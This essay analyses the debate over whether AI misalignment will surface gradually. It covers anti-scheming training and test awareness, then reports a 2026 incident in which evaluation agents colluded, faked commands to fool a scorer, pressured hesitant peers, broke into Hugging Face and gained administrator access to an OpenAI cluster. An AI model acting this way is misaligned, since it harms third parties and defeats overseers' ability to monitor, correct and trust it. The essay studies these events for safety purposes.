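Greenblatt described a way of doing this in *Iterated Development and Study of Schemers (IDSS)*, published in October 2025. Researchers would deliberately train many weak schemers that are easy to catch, use them to improve detection methods, and apply those methods to slightly stronger models. They would repeat this until they reached the models they were worried about. The plan resembles Barak's series of problems A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on, but Greenblatt also explains how it could fail. He treats it like a mathematical proof by induction,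 in which the methods must work on the weakest models that can scheme, and if they work at one level, researchers must be able to make them work at the next. He expects the second requirement to cause most of the difficulty, because stronger schemers are harder to experiment on. Simple behavioural tests and reading a model's chain of thought might be enough for weak schemers, but he sees no obvious way to extend them smoothly to powerful ones. He also thought there was a decent chance of substantial warning signs if the plan failed, which gives Barak some support.

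Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, agreed that progress would be fairly continuous but expected it to be very fast. He thought the most instructive failure would be one that closely resembled a takeover. An AI might scheme against its own company, seize the data centre or win the trust of the company's leaders, and do further damage before anyone shut it down. Several such incidents before the first successful takeover would give developers several chances to learn how to control AIs of that strength. Kokotajlo expected no such incidents, a prediction that events in 2026 would test. He asked Barak which survivable failures would be similar enough to the fatal one to help prevent it.

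Barak's reply dealt only with *AI 2027*. He thought its timelines were too aggressive and the differences between its successive AIs too large. He argued that if researchers did their job properly, each model would be better aligned than the last. Kokotajlo conceded that the timelines were somewhat aggressive but doubted that anyone could tell whether alignment was improving. He argued that because tests detect only some kinds of misalignment, models will probably appear better aligned over time, while the kinds of misalignment that no test can detect may be getting worse.

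*AI 2027* describes how this could happen. Developers at first get good behaviour mainly by prompting a model to play a helpful character. As they use more reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, the rewards distort that character. Kokotajlo's objection is serious for Barak because it holds even if each model differs only slightly from the last. If a test misses some kind of misalignment in one model, it will probably also miss it in a very similar successor.

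### The charge of being "anti empirical"

Barak complained that the book's sharp division between Before and After is "anti empirical". Every alignment experiment takes place Before, so he had the impression that no result, however good, would change the authors' minds.

Yudkowsky and Soares have often heard this complaint, and they answer it with a story. Before anyone has discovered Newton's laws, aliens offer humanity great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and threaten destruction for failing. Scientists then discover the laws, find that they give superb predictions in a thousand fields, and ask for permission to launch. The delivery would fail, because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light. The only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. A regulator would have to refuse permission because of that error, despite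 the laws' many successes.

The story shows that a great deal of evidence can come from the wrong conditions. But it depends on hindsight, since readers know that Mercury's orbit mattered. Most successful theories have some unexplained anomalies, and a regulator who refused every launch on such grounds would never approve one. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a realistic regulator probably could not tell that the answer had to be no, which is partly why they want humanity to leave the problem alone. They accept that engineers with robust tools and strong predictive theories sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as with some space probes. So evidence that people understood AI could change their minds, but a long record of good behaviour by AI would not be enough.

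Some commenters named results that would affect their views. One wanted to see models that almost never failed existing safety tests, which would mean they rarely refused a proper request, granted an improper one, induced psychosis, deleted a whole codebase or lied in their chain of thought. Developers say they will keep such problems under control, and the commenter wanted to see them do it before they built anything stronger. The other result was a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. Either would have substantially changed the commenter's expectations, though probably not the overall verdict.

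Another commenter warned against trying to drive failures to zero, because researchers with that goal will treat any fall in the failure rate as progress. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, explains that a treatment for scheming may remove it or teach the model to hide it better, and researchers stop seeing the bad behaviour in both cases. Barak's co-author made the same point about their joint study. As models become more aware of their situation and receive more safety training, the rate of observed misbehaviour should fall to zero by default, whether or not anyone has fixed the cause.

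Passing a test can still be evidence that a model is not scheming. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and that an honest model passes a certain test 99% of the time and a schemer 90% of the time. One pass lowers the chance of scheming only to about 19%, while one failure raises it to 71%. It is therefore empirical to learn more from a failure than from a pass. Twenty passes in a row would still bring the chance below 4% if a schemer risked giving itself away each time. If it passed because it could recognise tests, the later passes would add very little evidence. Barak relies on the first possibility when he observes that current AIs are not perfect at anything, and his critics worry about the second.

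The same demand applies to Barak's side. One commenter pointed out that companies can change their voluntary policies whenever they become inconvenient, and asked Barak for the least worrying event that he expected to lead to a pause in development. Barak did say that he would move towards the book's view if AI systems crossed a threshold after which they behaved in a completely strategic way, or if there were a new route to unlimited intelligence that needed no more computing power. The first is hard to use as a warning, because a completely strategic AI would try to conceal that it had crossed the threshold.

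### From America to Australia

A commenter who asked Yudkowsky for a fuller version of his argument agreed that conditions in which mistakes kill everyone differ from conditions in which they do not, but said the two might be similar in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's argument was too abstract to show that the risk of failure was high in this case.

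This is a good answer to the claim that an old method must fail in a new setting. It also shows that an optimist needs to know what the method depends on. Some American hairdryers burn out in Australia, where the mains voltage is nearly twice as high, but engineers can predict which ones because they know what a hairdryer needs to work. Nobody understands AI models well enough to list what they depend on.

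One likely item on the list is the incentive to betray. A commenter who shared Yudkowsky's view thought it obvious that an AI that can confidently take over has a reason to defect that a weaker one mostly lacks, and attributed the disagreement to "a brute difference in intuition". The incentive matters only if the AI already has goals its developers do not share. An honest Bob would not become a tyrant just because he had an army. The new setting is therefore dangerous mainly if training has produced hidden goals and the earlier tests have missed them.

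Developers might also be able to narrow the gap between the tests they can run and the decisive one. Another critic of the book suggested that they may only need an AI they can trust with year-long research tasks, which could then take over the work of aligning stronger systems. They could test it on very similar tasks, and the main difference afterward would be less oversight. An alignment method that only had to work on this AI would face a much easier problem than one that had to work on a superintelligence straight away. However, a scheming AI could still exploit the reduced oversight, and the AI's own alignment solutions would have to work on its successors.

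The methods may also improve in the meantime, and Barak is counting on this. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a reader quite sympathetic to the book's conclusion about today's techniques complained that the authors often state it without limiting it to those techniques.

Yudkowsky is right that even with small steps, people must still trust a method in conditions where nobody has tested it, and Barak's point about many chances does not answer him. But we cannot infer from this how likely the method is to fail, which depends on whether AIs develop hidden goals and can conceal them from every test until they are strong enough to win.

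## What AI systems and companies have done since

Barak's argument depends on dangerous tendencies becoming visible while AI is still too weak to do irreparable harm, and on developers fixing their causes. When he wrote the post, he could already cite some evidence on both points. That month, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, including Barak, had published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, the scheming study he mentioned in the thread.

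The researchers used covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, as a stand-in for scheming. They gave the models a short set of written principles against covert action and deception, and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 scenarios, that differed greatly from the training. OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards. The training also helped with models that already had hidden goals, though the researchers still found misbehaviour when they probed further.

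The 13% supports Barak, because o3 showed a tendency to act covertly long before any model could take over. The 0.4% is harder to interpret. The models often wrote in their chains of thought that they were probably being tested, and the researchers showed that more awareness of the test made covert actions rarer, while less awareness made them more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising tests. One of Barak's co-authors raised this danger in the thread and added that companies have commercial reasons to train directly against whatever misbehaviour they can see.

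### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. Each AI agent in the test gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with fewer safeguards than its products have, and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents still communicated with one another, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

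Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, a fault the test's designers had missed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they had read about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents obtained their flags, so they could have passed with the ones they already had.

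This is close to what Barak had predicted. The failure did real harm, but people survived it and could study it afterwards. The agents were also very unlike the patient schemers in the book. They wrote their plans in their chains of thought, quarrelled over shared equipment, and spent days on a problem that did not exist. An AI that waited for good odds, as in the threshold model, would have done none of this. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the incident a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its developers did not intend. That reading fits Barak's idea of bounded misalignment.

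Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, was less reassured. Before she joined the investigation, she had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately to steal answers. Six months earlier, in a typical known case of cheating, a single agent edited a test to make it pass. She felt that the July attack was more than halfway from that to a full takeover. This is only an impression, since there is no scale for measuring it. Her worry about concealment is more concrete, because about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked actions, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes were meant to fool the automatic scorer, but they could also mislead people reading the transcripts.

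Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to set up a lasting covert operation inside an AI company by about February 2027. They could then bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. She is not sure people will get another warning as clear as this one. Barak expects harms to grow in visible steps, and what happened in July was one, though it was large for a six-month period.

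### Agents that took up one another's goals

The coordination is harder for Barak to explain. He trusts models to monitor one another because each copy does the job in its own instructions. In July, agents with different tasks began working for the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others, and experienced agents pressured those with little time left into volunteering. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents as active when the attack took off. More than 90% of them joined it, though agents recognised that it was outside their tasks and unethical. A few refused and left. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

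Barak had said that monitoring would be in trouble if companies replaced many separate copies with a single entity that saw everything and talked to everyone. OpenAI did not choose to do this, but the agents moved towards it on their own when they pooled their information. They didn't need a secret long-term goal to do so. They had the same kind of task and the same scorer, so a cheat that worked for one would work for all.

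A monitor has no such stake in the cheat, and the evidence on monitors is better for Barak. OpenAI had systems that read its models' chains of thought but was not running them on these evaluations. The company says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, although some of the agents under investigation were copies of that model. It found 96 transcripts with faked actions but missed others, which the investigators think was mostly because the fakery was complicated. Barak allows for mistakes like these, and nothing suggests that the model was covering for its copies. But the agents had no chance to talk to it while they worked, so the incident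 doesn't show whether a monitor would resist the kind of persuasion that worked on hesitant agents.

Barak published his July essay on Windows on Theory on the 13th, the day of the last serious attack on Hugging Face and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. He imagined a future in which the public learns how powerful secret models have become because some of them "acted in the outside world without authority". In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter mentioned an earlier METR report in which one copy of a model had tried to get another to conceal evidence of misalignment. Barak replied that the detection of such incidents was a good sign, and that monitors could detect them because collusion was not widespread. He appears to have written this reply before OpenAI's disclosure. The comments on his LessWrong profile, as saved in September 2026, do not discuss the Hugging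 Face attack.

The incident also counts against, but does not refute, Kokotajlo's prediction that no AI would attempt something like a takeover of its own company and be stopped. Once Hugging Face had cut the agents off, they turned to OpenAI's own network and, after six more days of intrusion, had full administrator access to one of its research clusters by 19 July. But a cluster is only part of a company's computing power, and as far as anyone has shown, the agents were still trying to beat a test rather than gain lasting control of OpenAI. The evidence for these six days is also weaker, because the independent investigation did not cover them and the account comes from OpenAI. Developers now have one survivable failure that resembles a takeover in its methods, if not in its aim, but Kokotajlo thought they would need several.

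### Patches and causes

Barak wrote in 2025 that humanity might miss all its shots. A commenter replied that people were already seeing failures grow and were "doing one-off patches but nothing about the underlying problem". OpenAI's conduct before the July attack supports the commenter's claim.

The first message between agents dates from 12 May, during a training run, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. Barak had argued in the thread that if many copies of an AI tried to escape, developers might detect some of them. OpenAI's staff did notice one agent misbehaving, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal server. The security team blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, which happened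 to erase the agents' message board. The evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new one.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation who told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed the attack as it happened. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, about seven weeks after its staff saw the first signs. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that this was an open secret among them. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington in the week after the disclosure to push for the quick release of the company's latest model.

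OpenAI responded much more seriously over the following weeks. It called the incident a "warning shot", locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, and paused some of its training. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, quoted by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, that the company was slowing down because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI halted training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and kept a larger run on hold. It now requires monitoring of chains of thought whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When the most severe alerts go off, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

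These measures would help contain a similar failure, but most of them don't change the model's tendencies. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. That is good for customers, but it also means that a model can behave well in a product and very differently elsewhere, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares say about the success of commercial AI.

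OpenAI also looked for causes. It reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that complicated cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common as training went on. Training had rewarded some of the cheating, and the company believes the communication came from exercises in which agents were supposed to work together. This supports Barak's claims that bad behaviour often has a traceable cause and that researchers can foresee it, although OpenAI looked only afterwards. The company is now training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

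The scheming study raised the question of whether this will remove the tendency or teach models to hide it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for answering it. Outside researchers would trace misbehaviour to the training that reinforced it and assess whether the developer's remedies would reliably deal with the cause. The August investigation did neither, because METR and OpenAI had agreed to exclude the origins of the behaviour and the planned remedies.

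The delays to training also count in the company's favour. In August OpenAI wrote that it needed to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks, if necessary by slowing the growth of its models' abilities, and that the larger run would wait until smaller experiments had produced more evidence of alignment. Barak's co-author had complained that people put up with misbehaviour from a useful enough model, but OpenAI held back even though this put it at some disadvantage. However, OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough. It also has to gather that evidence with existing tests, which a model can pass either because it is better aligned or because it is better at recognising when it is being tested.

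Barak had written, apparently before the July incident, that people across OpenAI had heard the warning shots "loud and clear". He did not expect outsiders to take the company's word for it and hoped to convince them "with deeds rather than words". OpenAI has done a good deal since July, nearly all of it after a failure that its own staff had seen developing. Two weeks after OpenAI set out its new safeguards, Paul Christiano, who joined the board of its nonprofit in September to help oversee safety, wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He did not think that the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

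### Barak on a pause

In the 2025 thread, Barak said that the gradual view called for very different policies from the near-total ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want. By March 2026 he was more worried. He wrote on Windows on Theory that alignment was improving too slowly, and that developers had not stopped models from being dishonest or cheating, or made them resistant to deliberate attack. He added that developers needed to learn how to monitor and align systems made up of vast numbers of agents, a gap that the July incident exposed.

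He rejected the idea that current models were aligned well enough to take over alignment research and complete it. He thought alignment needs many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea, and that AI can help with these but will not be a "magic bullet". He also thought developers cannot wait for AI to solve alignment, because companies will meanwhile use AI for more and more important work, including research that makes AI more capable.

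In March, Barak was most troubled that society was unprepared for AI and showed no sign of preparing. He thought governments were not keeping up with the biological and hacking dangers, the economic disruption or the threat to democracy. He called this perhaps the best argument for a pause, but thought a pause was infeasible and doubted that governments would use the time well.

In July he took the idea of a pause more seriously and changed his mind about the best reason for it, which he now thought was that it would let safety research catch up. He was less convinced that it would help society adapt, since governments had reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and AI might turn out to be more like climate change. A pause also might not calm the race between companies. If they had to stop training new models but could still sell the old ones, they might compete even harder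 for customers before the pause ended.

Verification would also be difficult. Inspectors might be unable to tell safety research from capabilities work, and a company might disguise training as ordinary use of a model. Very intrusive inspections could give inspectors too much power. A pause might also protect the leading companies from new competitors, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured the countries that already had the bomb. Even so, he wanted research into verification and wrote that a verified pause "should certainly be one of the policy options we consider". Because OpenAI had only itself to check, its two-week halt that summer avoided these difficulties but did nothing to slow anyone else.
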